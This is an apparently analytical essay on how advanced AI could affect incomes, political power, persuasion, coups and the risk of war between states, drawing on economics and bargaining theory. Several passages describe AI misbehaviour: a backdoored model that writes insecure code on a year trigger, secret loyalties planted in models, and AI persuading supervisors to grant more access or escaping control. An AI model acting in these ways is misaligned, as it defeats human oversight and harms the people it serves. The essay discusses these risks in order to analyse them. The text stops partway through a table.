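Dividing a tenth of $1 trillion in profits equally among the world's nearly six billion adults would give each about $17. Giving it only to the poorest people would do much more good. Egger and colleagues (2022) studied a charity's one-time payments of about $1,000 to over 10,000 poor households in rural Kenya. Each dollar raised local economic activity by about $2.50, and prices hardly rose. Cash payments can therefore help people abroad, but voters in the countries with AI companies would have to agree to fund them, and few now support giving even 1% of national income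 in foreign aid.

Cheap AI could still help these countries in other ways. A village that has never had a doctor, for example, could gain a lot from an AI that gave free medical advice. A laid-off call center worker could use that advice too, but he would still need an income.

### Would people miss work?

Losing a job often harms people beyond the lost pay. Paul and Moser (2009) pooled hundreds of studies and found that 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people with jobs. Some had lost their jobs because they were already unwell, but studies that followed people over time found that their mental health got worse after they lost work and better after they found it. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) found that the death rate of long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania rose by 50–100% in the year after a mass layoff.

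People who receive money without losing a job do much better. Swedish lottery winners worked only slightly less and remained more satisfied with their lives many years later. This suggests that a good income without work need not make people miserable, although most of the winners still had jobs.

Hussam and colleagues (2022) tested whether work benefits people beyond the money it pays. In a camp for Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, they offered some adults paid work and gave others about the same amount in cash without requiring work. The work improved mental health considerably more than the cash did, and about two-thirds of the workers said they would do another week for no pay. The refugees had few other ways to fill their time, so people elsewhere might miss their jobs less than this result suggests.

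Part of the harm of unemployment also seems to come from feeling that one ought to be working. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, even though they had no job before or after. If AI left most people without jobs, being out of work might also lose its stigma. People might feel better about a payment that everyone receives as an owner than about one they have to claim because they couldn't find work. But retirees can usually look back on a career, and many still have the friends and skills they gained from it. A 22-year-old who has never had a job would have to make friends and learn skills some other way.

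## Would citizens keep political power?

People who lived on a government payment would need political influence to protect it from cuts like Alaska's, and AI could weaken that influence as well as their wages. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen gradually, even without a sudden leap in what AI can do. Their argument is a chain of claims:

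1. Economies, cultures and states now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems on course partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as addictive media, AI could pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
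5. The systems affect each other. A company that grows rich can buy influence over laws and public opinion, and use it to grow richer.
6. If all the systems drift away from what people want, people could permanently lose the power to command resources or change what happens.

Making every AI system obey its owner wouldn't prevent this, because the owners would have good reasons of their own to replace people.

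The argument depends most on the idea that governments treat people well partly because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for taxes and soldiers. Even autocracies needed educated workers, and South Korea and Taiwan became democracies about two generations after their rulers began investing in an educated workforce. States with less benign motives for educating people also needed something from them. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, found that many states built primary schools after civil wars to teach obedience.

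### One state, step by step

A hypothetical democracy raises 80 of every 100 dollars in tax from people's wages and spending, and the rest from companies. A strike by half the workers could put up to 40 of those dollars at risk. Firms then replace staff with AI because rivals that do so can charge less. Some years later, people supply only 20 of every 100 dollars, and a single AI company supplies 25. The same strike would now put at most 10 dollars at risk, while the company could threaten to take away 25 by moving abroad. Everyone still has a vote, but ministers have more reason to listen to the company.

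The government automates its own work too. AI systems don't take bribes, but people who apply for benefits no longer have a clerk to persuade. The police use AI to predict unrest, which makes it harder for a protest to grow large enough to worry the government. Ministers increasingly rely on AI to draft and explain laws. People get more of their news and companionship from AI products, and the companies that make these products lobby against limits on them.

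As wages fall, the government taxes the AI companies and pays everyone an income. This relieves poverty, but citizens come to depend on the state for their income. That gives the government economic influence over them, just as they lose the influence they had when the state depended on them.

Citizens who lose political power might still be well off. Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for a future in which living standards rise while people's influence shrinks. In "absolute disempowerment," AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

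The story becomes less certain with each step because voters could object at any point, for example by insisting that human officials decide benefit claims. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can still intervene, and suggest limiting what AI systems may own and tracking how many major decisions they make. But they doubt the limits would last, because a country that adopted them alone would give up growth and fall behind others. They write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

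### Is AI revenue like oil revenue?

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare the coming AI economy to countries whose governments live on oil money. Such a government gains little from educating its citizens, because it doesn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil runs out and oil producers still need some workers.

Drago and Laine would also conclude that the curse was taking hold if governments came to depend on AI companies for revenue about as much as Norway or Saudi Arabia depends on oil. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's government revenue and about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. By comparison, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022.

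But Norway is one of the best-governed countries in the world, so oil money doesn't have to ruin a government. Drago and Laine also discuss Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think the difference depends on whether rulers face a credible threat of revolt, which leads them to seek support by providing public services. Drago and Laine fear that AI surveillance and cheap drones would remove that threat. Even in Oman, better health care didn't come with the power to replace the ruler.

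Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. A simple comparison between countries can mislead, because weak institutions might cause both dictatorship and dependence on oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) therefore followed each country over time, with some data going back to 1800. They found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarianism, and many of their results suggested that resources help democracy.

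Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. They found that between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic about as often as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers, or five times as often when they counted only producers of at least $500 worth of oil per person. They think the change came from the nationalizations of the 1970s. Until then, a few foreign companies had kept most of the profits, so governments got little money from oil.

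They also criticize how Haber and Menaldo treated 53 countries that relied on resources. Haber and Menaldo judged that resources had helped or not affected 45 of them, because most had become more democratic over time. But countries without oil had made much more progress toward democracy, so resources could still have held some of the 45 back.

Andersen and Ross have the more convincing explanation, since oil money can't make a government less dependent on its citizens if the government never receives it. Their result has limits, though. Ross had long argued that oil hinders democracy, and the years after 1980 include the collapse of the Soviet bloc, when many countries with little oil became democratic at once. Most of this research is also about whether oil helps dictatorships last longer, and Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that it does. The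 research is weaker evidence that an established democracy would fail. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. AI revenue therefore looks more dangerous for people who already live under a dictator than for people in established democracies such as Norway or Canada.

The 1970s also suggest a drawback to the public funds and profit taxes that could replace wages. A government that captured most AI profits would resemble an oil state after nationalization, while one that left the profits alone would face extremely rich companies. Competition could ease both problems, because an AI company can lose its customers to a better model, whereas an oil field keeps its value when someone finds another way to drill. If rivals kept undercutting each other, much of the gain would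 go to the people and firms that use AI, and nobody would control an income like that from oil.

### Votes, personal AI and customers

Voters would keep the legal right to remove their government. Retired people are the best evidence that this right matters even for people who don't work or serve in the army. They vote in large numbers, and democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care. However, workers pay for much of this spending and expect to retire themselves, and they also count the votes and enforce the result. No country has tested whether elections would protect everyone if hardly anyone worked. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections would continue but matter less, because neither voters nor politicians could follow what AI systems were doing in their name.

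AI could also make citizens stronger. In a letter reprinted in Silicon Valley Daily's *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta* (2025), Zuckerberg promises "a new era of personal empowerment" and contrasts it with plans to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on "a dole." Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that could represent people's interests and keep pace with automated institutions.

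An AI delegate, or the AI lawyer that Zuckerberg wants everyone to have, would make people better at arguing but wouldn't make their labor needed. A strike works because the employer loses money without the strikers, and no lawyer can restore that leverage once machines do the work. Citizens might gain more from using AI to organize. Large groups have always found it hard to act together, and personal agents could help ten million people agree on a boycott or a candidate in an afternoon. This would help most where the government still had to tolerate boycotts and count votes, so citizens would need to protect those rights before they lost their economic leverage.

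Another objection is that owners need customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, so companies that impoverished everyone would seem to ruin themselves. But an individual company has little reason to keep households from becoming poor. If it gave them $1 billion and they spent 1% of it on its products, it would get back $10 million in sales. Companies as a group might do better with a tax that supported their customers, so some of them have a reason to back one. But they could also sell to each other, to governments and to wealthy owners. An economy can produce data centers, weapons and rockets without many ordinary buyers, and if AI did the work, the owners could have it make what they wanted.

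### Can AI win the argument?

Votes protect people less if somebody else can reliably change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI changes people's minds in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with AI about something unrelated to politics.

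| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement beyond the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week with the topics | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI that beat them | 9.7 points |
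| AI | Instructions to provide information | About 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions and helped choose the topics, and a £1,000 prize for the best persuader in each expert group gave the experts a reason to try hard. Any human persuader who matched the AI average could have done so by chance. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to people, depending on the group of persuaders.

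AI seems to have won by supplying more material. Its average reply was 294 words long and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers forced AI to write as briefly and slowly as a person, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and AI only tied with the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

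In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the comparison group. AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation.

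The experiments don't suggest that one chat can permanently change a voter's mind. The participants were also paid, and a campaign would struggle to get millions of people to message a stranger for 14 minutes. But a campaign that reaches people the day before an election doesn't need the effect to last for months, and someone who talks to an AI assistant every day could hear the same argument many times. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations have a larger effect.

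If rival parties used equally good AI to persuade voters, their efforts might largely cancel out, and voters might even learn something. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the AI would still have an advantage, because they could decide which positions it will argue for. A company could use this power to oppose its own regulation, and Kulveit and colleagues expect economic and cultural influence to reinforce each other in this way.

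### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

A small group could also take power quickly. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers got inside and voted against the decree within about three hours. When the Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office, it credited citizens who had resisted and soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. An army of drones would have carried out those orders fully unless somebody had designed it to do otherwise.

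*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove the need for accomplices in a coup. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which might spread into the military systems they help build. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover, hack opponents or design weapons.

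Nobody has carried out such a coup, and armed forces are slow to buy and trust new equipment. But models can have hidden behavior. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. A hidden loyalty that survived years of varied use would be harder to build, but inspectors can't assume they would find it.

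Davidson and colleagues want developers to make AI systems refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several independent bodies. Each additional user could misuse or leak the system, but giving access to a legislature, a court and an independent auditor would prevent a monopoly without giving everyone the same capabilities. Governments would need to set this up early, since a leader who already had an obedient AI army would have little reason to agree.

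### If nobody can control it

These protections depend on people being able to control AI. No institution can adjust to a superintelligence that people can't control. A court can't enforce an order against a system that can outwit everyone who tries to enforce it, and voters can't remove it from office. This is the hardest objection to any plan for adaptation, because people would have to avoid building such a system until they knew how to control it, rather than adapt to it afterward.

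Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, came close to making this objection in his November 22, 2026 essay, "Superintelligence is Arriving." He found it hard to imagine people controlling either AI that improves itself without limits or a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field," according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He argued that models no longer lack intelligence, only specialized know-how, experiments and practical connections to the world.

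His main evidence was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous math problem, which a mathematician had announced two days earlier after working with Claude. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that independent mathematicians considered the proof almost certainly valid. The result is remarkable, but experts can check a proof line by line, and most decisions in government or business can't be checked this way. It is also unclear what "1000x smarter" would mean. The gaps Wang lists could also take a long time to close, since people who expect slow change think experiments and know-how will hold AI back.

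Wang rejects a "handover" of society to AI and thinks everyone could have more agency if the industry leaves its "default path." He doesn't say whether Meta is on that path. In a later post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and praised Zuckerberg's call for labs to use most of their computing power to serve people.

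Chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI share the concern. In a signed statement published by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, they warn of a real risk that AI progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. A January essay from the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) goes further. Its author thinks the path to survival, if there is one, probably requires countries to restrict AI that can outthink people until alignment research catches up.

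Some critics reject the premise of superintelligence, as the computer scientist Cal Newport does in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people don't need to be smarter than a machine to control it, because what a system can do depends on the power people give it. A bank can limit what an AI agent may spend, require a second approval for large transfers and cut off its access if something goes wrong. This is a good answer for systems that people deploy gradually and can replace, but it is less reassuring if a system could persuade its supervisors to give it more access or find a weakness in the limits that no human had noticed.

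### What the public says it wants

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Another 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% felt both equally.

In a poll that spring by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of respondents preferred that the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred that AI develop as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

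In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. That figure includes people who would accept superintelligence after enough testing, and the institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The answers also depend on how respondents imagine a technology that nobody has seen.

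All three polls predate the Medicare breach and Wang's essay, so opinion may have changed since. Politicians were further apart in late 2026. After reading the essay, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reports. President Trump opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, which he called "almost completely good," though he said people had to be careful with it. The polls suggest most Americans would accept slower progress in return for safety rules. But they don't show how many would change their vote over it, and politicians can safely ignore even a large majority if it votes on other issues.

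## How could competition over AI lead to war?

Voters might accept slower progress, but a government that expects a rival to race ahead may refuse to slow down. Fear of a rival doesn't fully explain war, though, because fighting is a very expensive way to settle a dispute. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why countries ever fight when a deal would leave both sides better off.

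Suppose two countries are arguing over something worth $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. On average, each would gain $30 from war ($50 in winnings minus the $20 cost), so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Such deals exist even if one country is much stronger. With a 90% chance of winning, it would expect to gain $70 from a war and its rival would expect to lose $10, so both would prefer an 80–20 split.

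Anyone who claims that AI will cause a war therefore has to explain why the rivals would fail to reach such a deal. Fearon gives three reasons they might. Each side may have private information and a motive to lie about it. They may face a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side can't credibly promise to honor it after growing stronger. Or the stakes may be impossible to divide. He sets aside wars that leaders start because they are irrational or because other people will suffer the harm, though he thinks these causes matter too.

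### Secrets and bluffs

Suppose two countries are fighting over something worth $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is certain that it would win, each expects to gain $80 from a war, and no split of the $100 can satisfy both. They could find out who is wrong by comparing military secrets, but each would gain by exaggerating its strength, and revealing a war plan may ruin it. Warnings can therefore be dismissed as bluffs. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, as Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg."

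A government may also risk war knowingly. Suppose one country has even odds of winning a war that would cost it $20, and thinks the war is equally likely to cost its rival $5 or $45. It could demand $55 of the $100, which the rival would accept either way, or $95, which the rival would accept only if war would cost it $45. The larger demand brings in $62.50 on average, even though it leads to war half the time, so a government that cared only about the average would make it.

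AI could make war more likely by giving governments more military capabilities to hide. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) considers a period in which AI automates scientific research and technology advances much faster. If a government had a model that could break into a rival's air defenses, demonstrating it would prove the government's strength but also show the rival what to fix. The government might therefore keep the model secret, and the rival, unaware of it, might start a confrontation it would otherwise have avoided. Cotton-Barratt expects faster change to increase both the number of such secrets and their value.

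In theory, fully rational leaders with the same information would agree about who was likely to win. But Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders took a rival's stubbornness in a crisis as a sign that it was militarily stronger than they had thought. A government that overestimated its own AI might not discover its mistake until the fighting began.

### Promises that a stronger country wouldn't keep

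Commitment problems can cause a war even when nobody has any secrets. Suppose countries A and B share something worth 1 a year, such as influence over a region. Each year counts for 5% less than the year before, so the whole future is worth 20. The winner of a war would keep everything forever, and the war would cost each side 2, once. This year A would win with a chance of 40%. From next year, thanks to its AI, A would win with a chance of 90%. (These numbers are illustrative and don't estimate anything about the United States or China.)

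If B fights now, it can expect 60% of 20, minus 2, which is 10. A can expect 6. A permanent 60–40 split in B's favor would be worth 12 to B and 8 to A, so both should prefer it to fighting. But next year A could get 16 by fighting, so it would no longer accept a split that gave it 8. B can therefore count on at most the remaining 4. The best A can credibly offer is everything this year, worth 1, plus that 4 from next year, worth 3.8 today, for a total of 4.8. B does better by fighting now, when it can expect 10.

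The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let $p_1$ be A's chance of winning now and $p_2$ its chance later. The discount factor $d$ is what next year counts for compared with this year, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the costs of war. B prefers war now when

$$\frac{1-p_1}{1-d} - c_B > 1 + d\left(\frac{1-p_2}{1-d} + c_A\right)$$

The left side is what B expects from fighting now, and the right side is A's best credible offer. Multiplying both sides by $1-d$ and rearranging gives

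$$d\,p_2 - p_1 > (1-d)(c_B + d\,c_A)$$

The left side now measures the shift in power, and the right side measures what war would waste. In the example, the shift is 0.455 and the waste is 0.195, so B attacks.

| Case | Shift in power against waste | B's value from fighting now | A's best credible offer | B's value if A later takes all it can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance rises to 90%, war costs each side 2 | 0.455 against 0.195 | 10 | 4.8 | 1 |
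| A's chance rises to 90%, war costs each side 10 | 0.455 against 0.975 | 2 | 12.4 | 1 |
| A's chance rises to 50%, war costs each side 2 | 0.075 against 0.195 | 10 | 12.4 | 8.6 |

This condition follows from a more general one that Powell (2006) derives in *War as a Commitment Problem*. When this condition holds, no offer A could credibly make would satisfy B. When it doesn't, as in the second and third rows, peace is possible but not certain. Fearon's own condition, $d\,p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-d)^2$, is easier to meet because he assumes A will take everything it can once it is strong. Under that assumption, the last column applies and all three cases end in war. The difference matters for diplomacy because the outcome in the last two cases depends on whether B believes A will leave it more than A has to.

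B may not expect A ever to attack. As Fearon explains, a declining country like B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. He thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, when Russia was growing stronger, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself.

Greater openness can therefore make war less likely or more likely. It helps when both sides overestimate their chances, but here both sides know the odds, and B attacks because it knows that A is about to become stronger. Powell gives a related example from the 1930s, when Britain learned more about Hitler's aims and eventually concluded that no concession it could accept would satisfy him.

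### How speed and cost change the result

A slower shift in power makes peace easier. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 40% to 90% over ten years, by five points a year. A could let B have everything during those years, and B could still expect the same share afterward. That offer is worth about 10.4 to B today, slightly more than the 10 it expects from fighting. If the shift takes only one year, A's best offer is worth less than half as much. An intelligence explosion would be dangerous partly because it would leave the rising country little time to compensate its rival.

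Cotton-Barratt similarly thinks a lasting slowdown in AI progress would help, but he is wary of a temporary pause. If some countries worked in secret during the pause, or progress came in a rush afterward, the shift could be even more abrupt.

Sarah Kreps argues almost the reverse in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She thinks the main danger is miscalculation during a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, so getting there faster could make the rivalry more stable. This is a reasonable reply to the problem of secrets but a poor one to the commitment problem, since a faster arrival could make the same shift in power happen in fewer years.

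The cost of war matters as much as speed. Powell measures it as the share of the stakes that fighting would destroy. If the countries care almost as much about the distant future as about today, his condition becomes

$$\Delta(1-c) > c$$

where $\Delta$ is the rise in A's chance of winning and $c$ is the share destroyed. If A's chance rises by 50 percentage points, B attacks only if war would destroy less than a third of the stakes. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough to make B attack in this model, provided A is willing to be generous.

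A nuclear war between the United States and China would probably destroy far more than half of what they were fighting over. This is the best reason to expect peace, and an article from the Institute for Law & AI argues that nuclear deterrence matters more to the AGI race than AGI does. The winner of the race won't rule the world if deterrence survives, and if AGI undermines deterrence, it threatens international security no matter who wins. Fearon doubts that AI would defeat nuclear deterrence. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countermeasures could thwart attempts to find submarines or block missiles, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

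In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race is dangerous because governments expect the first country to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Even if this expectation is wrong, it could lead a country to attack. That country might also expect a limited attack, such as sabotaging a data center, to harm it much less than a nuclear war would.

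Powell points out that a country may also prefer one war to paying for deterrence forever. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, when he worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union "would either drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship. A country that had to rebuild its defenses every few months to keep up with a rival's AI could be tempted to go to war for the same reason.

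An advantage for whoever attacks first creates the same problem over a much shorter period. In the $100 dispute, if the country that strikes first wins 80% of the time, each side can expect $60 from a surprise attack, and no split gives both of them $60. A country that waits lets the other strike first, which Powell treats as another sudden shift in power. AI could increase the first-strike advantage if it helped an attacker disable the other side's communications in the first few minutes. Fearon doubts that such an advantage would cause a war by itself, since European leaders before 1914 also believed that striking first gave an advantage and had lived at peace with the same weapons. He thinks it makes other disputes harder to settle because fewer deals are safe from a surprise attack.

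### Stakes that seem impossible to share

Some disputes appear to have only two outcomes. In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over which prince would become king of Spain, and no one proposed that the candidates share the throne by alternating. The race to superintelligence looks similar because two countries can't both be first.

When the stakes can't be divided, Fearon thinks rivals can usually find something else to trade. Powell goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem. If each side had an even chance of winning a war, the two could toss a coin instead and avoid the damage of fighting, but they would need a way to make the loser accept the result. In an AI race, the rivals could agree that whoever came first would share the technology, but the other would have to trust the winner to do it.

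Cotton-Barratt suggests a harder case, in which one country strongly opposes anyone building powerful AI and another is determined to build it. They could still compromise on timing or safeguards, but a country that expected powerful AI to kill everyone might see little value in a compromise that only delayed it.

Other concessions are dangerous because they make the rival stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to demand more. Similarly, a country that sells advanced chips to settle one dispute may face a stronger opponent in the next. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's, that rational countries can keep making concessions without fighting if each one shifts power only slightly. War becomes possible when a single concession causes a jump in power. A government could sell chips in small batches and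 stop if the deal went wrong, but it couldn't take back a copy of its best model once it had handed one over.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one country's efforts to make itself safer make another country less safe. Suppose the United States builds a huge data center to find and fix weaknesses in its own power grid. The same computers could also search China's grid for weaknesses. Chinese officials can't be sure how the United States will use the computers next year, so they build a data center too. American officials may then take China's data center as proof that China is racing.

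The security dilemma explains arms races better than it explains wars. Fearon points out that two countries that frighten each other still have good reason to avoid the damage of a war. Their fear is more likely to lead to war if they also face one of the problems above, such as disagreeing about who is stronger.

AI makes that disagreement more likely. Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can count warheads, but AI "escapes easy counting," as Rendall and colleagues put it, and tests of what models can do are imprecise and often measure the wrong thing. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a country has, but that number soon becomes a poor guide to its AI capability. If the cost of running a model keeps falling tenfold a year, a country could run ten times as many copies a year later without any new buildings that satellites could detect.

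Rendall and colleagues add that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had hacked its systems. Its leaders could count their weapons correctly and still be badly wrong about how many would work. The rival might also overestimate how much its hack would achieve, so both sides could expect to win.

### Two ways to lose the peace

Cotton-Barratt sorts these dangers by whether a workable peace exists. In what he calls "fundamental instability," there is no peaceful arrangement that everyone has an interest in keeping, as in the first row of the table. In a "failure to navigate," a workable arrangement exists but leaders fail to reach it. They may misjudge who is stronger, hold out for terms they wrongly consider fair, or run out of time to build trust in an unprecedented agreement. National pride could also lead them to reject an agreement that limited their sovereignty.

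He thinks the second danger is probably easier to reduce. Researchers could help governments reach a shared understanding of the situation, and governments could start working out early how to share the power that AI brings. He thinks sharing money alone wouldn't be enough, because many people and institutions want a say in what happens.

Cotton-Barratt also explains why ignorance about AI's effects shouldn't reassure anyone. Someone who knew nothing else might think AI equally likely to raise the risk of nuclear war tenfold or to cut it tenfold. These possibilities don't cancel out, because if the risk is now 0.5% a year, it would become either 5% or 0.05%, which averages about 2.5%, five times today's risk. The 0.5% is only an example, and he isn't confident in any estimate. He can't tell whether war, AI that escapes human control or permanent totalitarian rule is the greatest danger.

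A leader's interests can also differ from the country's. Cotton-Barratt lists this among the irrational causes of war, and a commenter on LessWrong objected that the label could lead people to underestimate the problem. Powell's analysis of domestic politics supports the objection, because a war that is bad for a country can be rational for its ruler.

Suppose a ruler keeps 80% of his country's wealth while in power and would keep 20% if he lost power. In the $100 dispute, a peace deal would bring his country $50 but leave him only an even chance of staying in power, so he expects $25. A war would destroy $20 of the $100 and give his country an even chance of winning the other $80, and victory would keep him in power. The country can expect $40 from war, $10 less than from peace, but he can expect $32, $7 more than from peace. Cotton-Barratt worries that AI could let dictators hope to rule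 without human support, which would give them less reason to avoid an unpopular war.

### Why many routes to war look unlikely

In a 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak examined six ways AI could lead to war and found most of them unlikely. The bargaining model also gives reason to doubt several common claims about AI and war.

If robots replaced soldiers, fewer soldiers would die in a war, so countries would have less to lose by fighting. That would leave fewer deals that both sides prefer to war, but it wouldn't remove them all, because civilians would still die, trade would still collapse and nuclear weapons would still exist.

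Competition over AI could also lead to war because a country with much better AI would be tempted to conquer its rivals. If everyone could see its advantage, it could demand concessions and usually get them without a war, though its rivals would be worse off. War is more likely when the rivals doubt the advantage, or when they see it coming and still have time to attack first.

Mass unemployment could also lead a government to start a war as a distraction. But a war against a nuclear power would endanger the government too, and would use money it could spend on the unemployed. This motive is most plausible for a ruler who expects to lose power anyway.

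Faulty advice from an AI system could also mislead a government into war, or an AI system could start a war itself. Neither requires rational leaders to fail to reach a deal, so the bargaining model can't rule them out.

The model also can't predict when a war will start. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares the outbreak of a particular war to a coin landing heads. Rivals can keep secrets and distrust each other's promises for decades without fighting, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. So war could remain improbable even if an AI race made it more likely.

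### How AI could make peace more likely

AI could also make some disputes less worth fighting over. Rendall and colleagues suggest that rapid growth might ease tensions and largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict. In the bargaining model, the less a country values the prize, the more heavily the same destruction weighs against fighting for it. Growth would help less if the countries were fighting over dominance, since only one of them can be dominant however rich both become.

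Better judgment could also prevent some wars. AI might be less prone than people to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort decisions in a crisis. Cotton-Barratt thinks it could help leaders understand a fast-changing situation and find agreements that people would miss. For example, a system that searched thousands of combinations of chip sales, arms limits and trade terms might find many possible outcomes to a dispute that seemed to have only two.

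An AI inspector could help governments verify agreements without exposing their secrets. Suppose two governments agree to limit the size of their training runs, but neither will let the other's engineers into its data centers. An inspector that both trusted could examine everything and report only whether each side had kept to the limit. The governments would first have to make sure that nobody had given the inspector a hidden loyalty and that it couldn't leak what it saw.

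The commitment problem is harder to solve. Cotton-Barratt imagines an AI arbiter with enough authority to enforce a treaty. In the first case in the table, an arbiter that could hold A to the 60–40 split would give both countries more than they expect from war. But this would work only if A could not switch off or overpower the arbiter, even after A's own AI had made A much stronger. He thinks people are far from being able to trust AI with such a role.

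A shared danger might lead rivals to cooperate sooner. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game and finds that adding growing risks to the model, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. Both governments would have to take the danger seriously, and each would need a way to check that the other had slowed down.

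The main reason not to rely on AI tools for inspection and negotiation is that they may come too late. Cotton-Barratt expects the risk of war to rise before the tools are good enough and before governments trust them. He therefore wants developers to work on them ahead of other uses of AI, since doing so could shorten the dangerous period.

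## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI?

A government with a motive to attack might still decide against it, because it would need a target it could destroy and would have to survive the retaliation. Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied this decision for RAND in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They ask what continued progress toward AGI would mean for peace, without predicting whether anyone will build it.

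The later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, identifies four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*. The table adds an example of what might push a leader toward or away from an attack.

| What a leader would weigh | More tempting to attack | Less tempting to attack |
|---|---|---|
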